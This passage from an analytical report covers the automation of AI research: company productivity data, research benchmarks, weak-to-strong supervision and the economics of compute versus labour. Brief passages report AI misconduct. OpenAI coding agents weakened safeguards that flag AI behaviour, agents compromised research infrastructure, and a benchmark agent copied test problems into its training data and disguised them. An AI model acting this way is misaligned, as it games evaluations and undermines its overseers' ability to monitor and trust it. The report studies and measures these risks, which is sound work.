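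Agents are also very good at some other engineering. For example, OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure. So it is misleading to treat the software part of AI research as something agents will take over all at once. Some of it may remain difficult after agents have learned to do parts of the analysis.

### Where people's effort goes, and what they complain of

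OpenAI also tracked which areas of research its people worked on. Their contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, grew by 77 per cent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any area. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face. It treats the count as a rough indication of effort, not a full record of working time. Because the count is by area, it can't show whether researchers now spend more of their day planning experiments or checking agents' work.

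In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. When OpenAI asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers said people had come up with them. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

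OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team willing to lose 40 per cent of its people must think that agents make the rest at least about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). That is well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

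Even a gain of 1.7 times may be too high, because large teams rarely lose output in proportion to the people they lose. If a 40 per cent cut reduced output by only 30 per cent, the same answer would imply a gain of about 1.4 times. The question was hypothetical, but people who imagine losing colleagues may answer more carefully than people who guess how many times faster they work.

### Counting code and measuring research

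Companies can easily count lines of code and tokens, but neither measures research. Hugging Face's two-line fix for the random-number fault in SmolLM3 would rank below almost any routine change by lines of code, although the fault had forced the company to restart its main training run. Token counts are closer to a measure of cost, because an agent uses tokens whether it succeeds or fails, and a wordier agent uses more.

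Lines of code are a poor measure even of how much ordinary work someone has done. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI judge estimated how long one employee's work with agents would have taken by hand. The number of lines of code the employee committed each day explained about 46 per cent of the variation in these estimates. Some lines are harder to write than others, and some code never reaches the shared codebase. The judge's estimates could also be wrong by a factor of two or three.

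Counting experiments covers some of the scientific work, but it has a similar problem. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Researchers were using agents more, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not explain the whole increase. Researchers may also learn less from many badly chosen experiments than from one good one.

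Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 better measures. Chan works at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. The proposals cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still understand and control the work:

| Source of data | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's results on research tasks; results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research; signs of misaligned behaviour; the compute needed for a given level of ability |
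| Surveys | Staff views on AI's usefulness; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; how much of AI's work has defects; AI's attempts to subvert research |
| Company figures | Number, seniority and performance of researchers; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

Several of these address what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If agents produce twice as much code and people review only as much as before, the gap widens even if the agents make no more mistakes per line. AI can also help with the checking, which could narrow the gap.

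Recording defects would show whether review is keeping up. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Errors in a laboratory's own experiments could be harder to find, since outsiders can't examine those experiments. A record of attempted subversion might include a case OpenAI reported in October, in which two of its coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

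No single measure is enough to track the automation of AI research. Compute's share of research spending should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it will also rise if a company buys more chips. A fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score is direct evidence of progress, but people rather than AI may have made the discoveries behind it. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures. They would be especially worried if AI took a larger part in important decisions while defects in its work increased.

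Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with some cheap measures: asking staff about AI's role in major decisions, recording how researchers spend their time, and listing what AI may do without approval. Tracking researchers' time raises privacy problems, and companies may not want competitors to see how they divide their compute. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report such sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry totals.

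## Tests in which AI systems do AI research

A company's records of delegated work depend on both how able its AI agents are and which jobs its researchers choose to give them. In a controlled test, every system gets the same job under the same conditions, and sometimes people do the job too. The jobs range from rerunning someone else's program to deciding what to try next when an investigation has gone wrong.

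### Reproducing published work

*CORE-Bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest of its three levels, an agent receives a paper's code, its data and a file of notes. The agent has to install the code's dependencies, run the code and answer questions about the results.

Much of this work consists of clearing small obstacles. In one task, the code crashed because the name of its folder exceeded a 108-byte limit in the operating system. An agent using GPT-5.4 worked out the cause, changed one setting to avoid the limit, and got the right answer.

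Clark's *Automating AI Research* gives the best score on the benchmark's hardest tasks in September 2024 as 21.5 per cent. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95.5 per cent, and one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then examined the agents' logs and found faults that weaker agents had never got far enough to expose. They found 15 errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file of old results. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected set, and four others missed one each.

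The scaffolding made a surprisingly large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent of the corrected tasks with OpenAI's own scaffolding and 51 per cent with the scaffolding built by CORE-Bench's creators. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score with the CORE-Bench scaffolding, so a low score may only mean that the model and the scaffolding are badly matched.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether agents help people reproduce results from papers. Five of the researchers made 25 attempts with an agent and 25 without, using 20 papers. The attempts without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of those attempts reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, a person started the agent and it did all the work from there. The experiment was small and the participants had designed it, but they assigned the papers at random.

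CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to run, so the science and most of the programming are already done. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, with clarifications from the papers' authors. The agents had to write all the code themselves and weren't allowed to look at the original code. Starace and colleagues then ran each submission on a fresh computer, so that an agent couldn't get credit for typing in the published numbers.

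They graded the submissions against 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, written with the papers' authors and arranged in a tree with a weight on each branch. Suppose a paper's main method has weight 3 and a side experiment has weight 1. An agent that meets 60 per cent of the requirements for the method and none for the experiment scores (3 × 60 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 45 per cent. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model did most of the grading.

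Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main trial, scoring 21 per cent. Most of the other models often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 per cent. The human score is the best of three attempts, so it somewhat overstates typical human performance. o1 was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day.

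Those models are now old, and a newer test suggests that partial credit can overstate what agents achieve. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 93 reproduction tasks from 12 areas of research. The best agent earned 59 per cent of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13 of the results. For 71 other tasks, no agent fully reproduced the result. The agents often built plausible models and got simulations to run, but they did worst at validating the results. A partial reproduction is of little use to a researcher who needs to know whether a finding holds.

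### Improving a fixed target

In METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, agents and human experts worked on seven machine-learning engineering problems. On most of them, they could run a program at any time to check their score. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

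PaperBench showed the same pattern a few months later. Starace and colleagues suspect that people score low at first because they are still reading, whereas an agent writes a lot of code at once and then fails to find ways to improve it. This description of agents was fair in 2024, when they rarely made good use of a second day. It fits today's agents much less well, since they have rebuilt programs that would take a person weeks.

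*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve a pretrained model, a job that AI companies do for every new model. An agent receives a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve it on and ten hours with one H100, a powerful GPU. It gets no training data or starter code, but it can search the web. It may not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. The test covers 28 combinations of four pretrained models and seven benchmarks.

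In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion weights, to solve HumanEval's short Python problems. Gemma solved none of the first 20. The agent found training data, wrote a filter to remove anything that looked like a HumanEval problem, and started training on 203,178 examples. After almost six hours, a time limit stopped the training at 38 per cent. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. That training finished, but the new model wouldn't load until the agent had tracked down a missing file. It solved 28.7 per cent of the problems, and another round of training raised that to 37.3 per cent. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

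In March 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent over all the combinations. The untrained models averaged 7.5 per cent, and the official versions that companies trained averaged 51.1 per cent. But the untrained models reached 18.1 per cent when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt. Much of the agents' gain therefore probably came from teaching the models to give answers in the right format.

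Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these results for one of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

| Benchmark subject | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Short Python programs | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
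| Health advice | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Contest mathematics | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

The untrained model averaged 4.5 per cent, so GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that Alibaba did. The comparison favours agents in that they train a separate model for each benchmark, while the official version has to be good at everything. Rank and colleagues reported that one agent's model beat Hugging Face's official SmolLM3 at calling functions, by 91 per cent to 84, but it was trained only for that task. Agents are also at a disadvantage, because companies use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training and an agent gets ten.

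The agents in Rank and colleagues' trials showed little originality. All mainly trained the model to imitate example answers, then worked on improving the data and settings. Only agents using Claude tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. Most agents stopped well before the ten-hour limit.

Some of the agents also cheated. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for violations, and any run it flagged was given the untrained model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, also had the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training,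 it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context window.

Anthropic has repeated a narrower test with each new model. Claude receives a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, with no GPU, and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose quickly:

| Model | Date | Speed-up |
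|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× |

Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4. Mythos Preview reached 52. Speed-ups multiply, so a speed-up of 4 takes two halvings of the running time and a speed-up of 52 takes 5.7. By that count Mythos Preview got almost three times as far as the person, rather than 13 times, although later halvings are usually harder to find. The human estimate also covers at most one working day, so it is weak evidence of how far a person would get in a month.

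Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is, and that people should not expect the same gain in real training. Companies have already tuned their training programs heavily, and those programs run on thousands of chips, much like the serving code that agents at OpenAI usually fail to write without help. The rise from 2.9 to 52 is still meaningful because every model started from the same program.

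### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

In all these tests, somebody had already decided what the agent should build or improve. Teams of Claude agents had more freedom in a project Anthropic published in April 2026. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can study a small version of it now with two models.

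In the usual form of this experiment, the weak model answers a set of questions and researchers train the strong model on those answers, including the wrong ones. The strong model might simply copy the mistakes, or it might work out what the weak model was trying to do and surpass it. Researchers measure the result against two limits. The floor, *w*, is the weak model's own score. The ceiling, *c*, is the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores *s* after training with weak supervision, the share of the gap it has recovered is

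(s − w) / (c − w)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the ceiling is 80 per cent. Recovering 23 per cent of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6 per cent, and recovering 97 per cent would bring it to 79.4 per cent.

In Anthropic's project, two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour.

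The comparison was unequal because the two researchers together worked about 80 hours over a week, a tenth of the agents' total. Nobody knows how much the researchers would have recovered with ten more weeks, though they might well have closed much of the gap. But a company can run 800 hours of agents' work within days, while hiring and briefing ten times as many researchers takes months.

Anthropic says the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", but leaves the cause open in its summary. Two explanations seem likely. The agents tried many methods against the same score, which tends to select methods that suit the models and questions in that test. Improvements found on small models also often shrink or vanish on large ones, as Hugging Face learned in its own trials. Human researchers face both problems, and deal with them by checking promising ideas on fresh data and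 larger models before believing them.

People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Clark adds that a researcher gave the agents a starting research direction. The scoring rules let the agents tell after every experiment whether they had made progress, but many open research questions have no such score. Inventing the measure of the recovered gap was a large part of the research, because it turned a vague worry about supervision into a problem an agent could work on.

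### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to test research judgement more directly. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and lost time before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

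Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64 per cent. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' proposals won about 20 per cent of the time.

Both results depend heavily on how Anthropic picked the moments. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and each picks a sound next step 70 per cent of the time. If Anthropic looks only at moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will choose well at 70 per cent of them and seem much better. At moments when the researcher chose well, the model can at best match the researcher. So the 64 per cent result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, nor does the 20 per cent result mean that its proposals were usually bad.

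The improvement between models is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same 129 moments. In a sample this small, chance could easily shift either score by four or five points. The 13-point rise is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The judge is another weakness. It had information about where the researcher's choice led, but not about where the model's proposal would have led, because nobody carried it out. The proposal might have caused a detour of its own. The judge is also a Claude model, so it may be biased towards the kind of step that another Claude model would suggest. All these decisions came from investigations that a person had already judged worth doing, so a model could be good at them and still be poor at choosing what to investigate.

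### Whether skill falls as goals become vaguer

These tests may suggest that AI gets steadily worse as the goal becomes less well defined. Agents have saturated CORE-Bench, come close to matching official post-training, and lost most comparisons with researchers who had chosen well. In METR's test of judgement, staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, which also fits this pattern.

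But the goal isn't the only thing that changes from one test to the next. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, kept the goal equally precise throughout and changed how much of the work was left to do. They chose 100 recent machine-learning papers and fixed one published number for the agent to reproduce from each, such as an accuracy of 79.42 per cent on a set of satellite images. The papers differ in what their authors released:

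| Released by the authors | Left for the agent | Best agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the code | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code | Write the code, then train and test | 15% |

Success fell by almost two-thirds, although the goal never became vaguer. Some of the fall may be due to the papers, since work published without code may be harder for anyone to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code. Today's best agents would also succeed more often, because the four models tested did not include the strongest ones. Even so, all four did worst when they had no code to start from.

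The failed attempts used on average only 29 per cent of the computing time they were allowed, so a lack of it doesn't explain the failures. The agents' most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. A careful researcher would make those checks without being told to. Poor judgement can therefore make an agent fail even when its goal is a single number.

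The results for Qwen3-4B weren't consistently better on tasks that are easier to check either. As expected, GPT-5.6 Sol did best at teaching it to call functions, which a program can check exactly, and fell furthest behind the official version in creative writing, which another model has to judge. But Claude Opus 4.8 came closer to the official version in creative writing than in calling functions, and it beat the official version at health advice, which a model also grades.

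The weak-to-strong project fits least well with the idea that agents' performance simply declines as questions become more open. Its question was the most open of any that agents worked on for themselves, and they did far better than the two researchers. They had no method to follow, but they had an exact score. An agent seems to cope well without a method as long as it can measure its progress and uses the measurement. Results are weaker where nobody has found a good score, but the tests are also less reliable because people or models have to grade them by opinion, so it is hard to say how steep the decline is. The decline also isn't fixed, because each time researchers find a way to score a vague goal, it becomes the kind of goal that agents are good at pursuing. So far, people have done most of the work of finding ways to score such goals.

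## Engineering labour, computing power or ideas: what limits AI progress

An agent that did all of a laboratory's engineering would speed up AI progress only to the extent that engineering limits it. Laboratories also need computing power for experiments and good ideas about what to try. People disagree about which of the three is the bottleneck.

The bottleneck is the input that would speed up progress most if each input were increased by the same proportion. If 10 per cent more engineering work would speed up a laboratory's progress by 3 per cent, and 10 per cent more experiment compute would speed it up by 6 per cent, compute is the bottleneck, although more engineering still helps. The bottleneck can move, because a laboratory that gets much more of one input usually runs short of another. OpenAI expects this in its own research as agents take over more tasks. It expects its researchers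 to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it thinks compute may limit progress more than it does now.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a researcher spends a day and a half preparing a trial and then waits a day and a half for it to run. An agent makes the preparation ten times as fast, so it takes 0.15 days. The trial then takes 1.65 days instead of 3, which makes her 1.8 times as fast. Even if the preparation took no time, she would still wait a day and a half for each trial, so she could never be more than twice as fast.

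This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine would often help less than people hoped. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, the total speed-up is 1/0.55, or 1.8. Waiting now takes up 91 per cent of the researcher's time, so making the preparation another ten times as fast would only raise her total speed-up to 1.98. With *f* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, the speed-up is 5.3, and no value of *s* could raise it above 10. Brooks applied the same reasoning to programming tools.

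Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but a researcher whose preparation now takes little time can change it. She can check her code more carefully so that fewer runs fail, test an idea on a smaller model first, stop hopeless trials early or make the training program faster. These all use extra labour to save compute, so the value of extra labour depends on how well it can replace compute.

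### Replacing compute with labour

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Suppose a laboratory's research effort *F* depends on experiment compute *K* and labour *L*. Both start at 1 and have equal weight:

F = (½Kᵐ + ½Lᵐ)^(1/m), where m = 1 − 1/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In this formula it stays constant however much of each input the laboratory has. Now multiply labour by ten, keep compute fixed and assume that progress is proportional to *F*:

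- If σ is 1, *m* is 0 and the formula involves dividing by zero. But as σ approaches 1, *F* approaches √(K × L), so progress rises by a factor of √10, or 3.2.
- If σ is 0.5, *m* is −1. Progress rises by a factor of 1 / (½ + 1/20), or 1.8, exactly as in Amdahl's law.
- If σ is 0, labour can't replace compute at all, and *F* equals whichever input is smaller. Progress doesn't rise.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
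|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, a fixed amount of compute eventually caps progress, however much labour the laboratory has. But the laboratory may be a long way from that cap. With ten times the labour, it would make almost the same progress at an elasticity of 0.8 as at 1.

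Agents complicate this picture because they also need computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run models for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A GPU running a coding agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so a laboratory that multiplies its AI labour must either buy more chips or leave less compute for experiments.

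### Evidence from companies' spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute can replace researchers. They used 27 observations of the choices made by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by using far more compute per person. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that a company uses about six times as much compute per person when wages double relative to the price of compute.

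However, raw compute may be the wrong measure. If an experiment is informative only when it is close in size to the company's best models, experiments become more expensive as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing compute with the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, but the companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as they would if researchers could not replace experiments. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

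So the same data suggest either that labour replaces compute very well or that it can't replace it at all. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and both rest on weak data. The companies don't publish their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI. That is a problem for the second version, because the number of near-full-size experiments then never changes. The first version is fragile too, since its estimated elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They regard the two results as similar, but an elasticity below 1 means that fixed compute eventually limits progress.

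Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90 per cent went into experiments. That would make experiment compute nine times as large as training compute, instead of a third as large as assumed. The estimate defines experiments broadly, as all training that did not directly shape a public model, and Whitfill and Wu's source may have drawn the line elsewhere. An error that was the same every year would not affect the estimates of σ, which depend only on changes, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was stable.

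How quickly experiments grow in size matters as much as how many there are. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in their models. For the innovations that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled each year. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The compute needed for experiments has therefore grown more slowly than training compute, which falls between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also treats the question as open and calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

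A second way to estimate the importance of labour is to look at spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much a small increase in that input would help, because otherwise the company could get more research for the same money by shifting some of it between inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. On that basis, 10 per cent more labour would raise research effort by about 3 per cent, and 10 per cent more of everything else, mostly compute, would raise it by about 7 per cent. Compute would be the bottleneck by the definition above. But the estimate dates from 2024, before agents did much of the work.

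OpenAI's survey, which asked people what they would give up to keep their agents, gives a similar result. The median answers were 40 per cent of a team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing power. If those losses would be equally harmful and σ is 1, labour has a weight of about 41 per cent and compute about 59 per cent. Unlike the salary figures, these guesses reflect how teams work now.

A proper experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive and suggest that companies could instead ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. The answers would help estimate the weights but probably not the elasticity, σ. With equal weights, doubling labour multiplies progress by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1 and by 1.47 if it is 2.58, and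 no manager can judge progress precisely enough to tell these apart. The differences become large only when labour grows tenfold or more, and no laboratory had tried such an increase before agents arrived.

### How much progress comes from better algorithms

Experiments and labour mostly go into improving algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a laboratory needs to reach a given level of capability. The name is slightly misleading because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, better training data also counts.

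Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates they collected range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for the whole training process, with several around threefold. The estimates differ partly because they cover different parts of training. An estimate for pretraining, for example, leaves out what companies have learned about reinforcement learning.

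Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. If efficiency triples in a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Because the two gains multiply, we can use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the growth. Efficiency accounts for log 3 / log 13.5, or 42 per cent. With the same growth in compute, its share would be 21 per cent if efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, and 60 per cent if it grew tenfold. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of overall progress to something other than larger training runs and more spending on data.

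Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally guessed. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, expects capabilities to improve even faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, whether or not training runs grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The disclosure doesn't cover every model, and a commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

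Compute still matters when training runs are small, because experiments need it too. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If Anthropic divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, then for a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, it would have used nine times as many on experiments. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train the final model, but researchers use a great deal of compute to find them.

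### Algorithms that work only at scale

Larger models also make some algorithms more valuable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports a comparison by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. In training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, the older design needed 6 times as much compute to match the Transformer. At 10¹⁷ operations it needed 28 times as much, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that it would have needed 91 times as much at the scale of the original Transformer in 2017.

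If laboratories had stopped enlarging their models at 10¹⁵ operations, the same idea would have given only a sixfold gain. So some of what people count as algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, and the 42 per cent in the calculation above is not due to algorithms alone. Such ideas are also harder to find, because a method that looks useless on a small model may work very well on a large one. A laboratory therefore has to pay for a large trial or rely on somebody's judgement that the method will improve with scale.

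Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many algorithms are scale-dependent but thinks this matters little for forecasts. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so most of the measured gain should come from the new methods. This argument is reasonable if his guess is right, and he calls on companies to publish the data. Cunningham and colleagues offer another reason for caution about Gundlach's result. Researchers may have found so many algorithms that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing, and might have found different ones if compute had been fixed.

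### Inspiration and perspiration

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic, argue that most AI progress comes from engineering and that AI can therefore automate most of it. They count the Transformer among the few great ideas in AI's recent history, along with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Such ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Favaro and Clark cite Edison's remark that genius is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration, and observe that AI is taking over more and more of the hard work.

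They also address the objection that choosing the right problems, which people still do, matters most. Even if Claude never learned to do this well, people could spend most of their time choosing directions while agents did the rest, so each researcher would direct far more work than before. In his own newsletter, Clark adds that AI systems without creative insights could probably still advance AI, but more slowly. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its "Move 37". In Clark's view, AI had produced no more impressive insight in the ten years since, which he takes as a weak sign that such insights may be slow to come.

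The perspiration argument is convincing about where most of the effort goes, but rare ideas can produce much of the gain from a small share of that effort. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 91-fold gain like the one extrapolated for the Transformer equals about four years of ordinary progress. However, the Transformer's advantage grew that large only because engineers kept making it run on more chips. The idea and the engineering multiplied each other's effect, so it is hard to say which limited progress.

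Favaro and Clark also give compute a larger role than Edison's remark suggests. They write that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how soon it gets the results. They add that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute. They accept that a shortage of chips or electricity could stall progress, though they think this is unlikely.

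One Anthropic employee says that people now come up with the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. If that is accurate, a team is now more likely to be waiting for new ideas or free GPUs than for engineering work.

Some of the strongest statements about compute are about business rather than research. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, OpenAI's president was discussing the need for enough chips to serve a growing number of customers when he suggested that the laboratory with the most compute will eventually win. A company can have too few chips to serve its customers without its research being held back, especially if it gives its researchers priority.

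### GPUs that found other work

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI suddenly restricted some of its research for safety reasons. This created a small natural experiment, a situation in which outside events change one thing much as an experimenter might.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service its training runs relied on, then restored it with many more restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new environment. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

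On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These percentages imply that other models had been using almost three times as many GPUs as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by about 2 per cent.

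Within a week, researchers found other uses for nearly all the GPUs that Astra had released. They evidently had more experiments in mind than GPUs to run them on, which suggests that compute was scarcer than ideas worth trying. During the July decline, GPUs were available, but teams had to rebuild their workflows before using them. Engineering therefore limited how much compute they could use for a while, although the deliberate pause also caused some of the decline.

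The August figures show how many GPUs were in use, not how much researchers learned from using them. The replacement experiments may have been much less valuable, since researchers had presumably ranked them lower before the restrictions. The figures also cover only reinforcement learning at one company in one week. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the same numbers as a measure of how much a safety restriction achieves even in a company that wants it to work.

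### Signs that compute is not yet a hard limit

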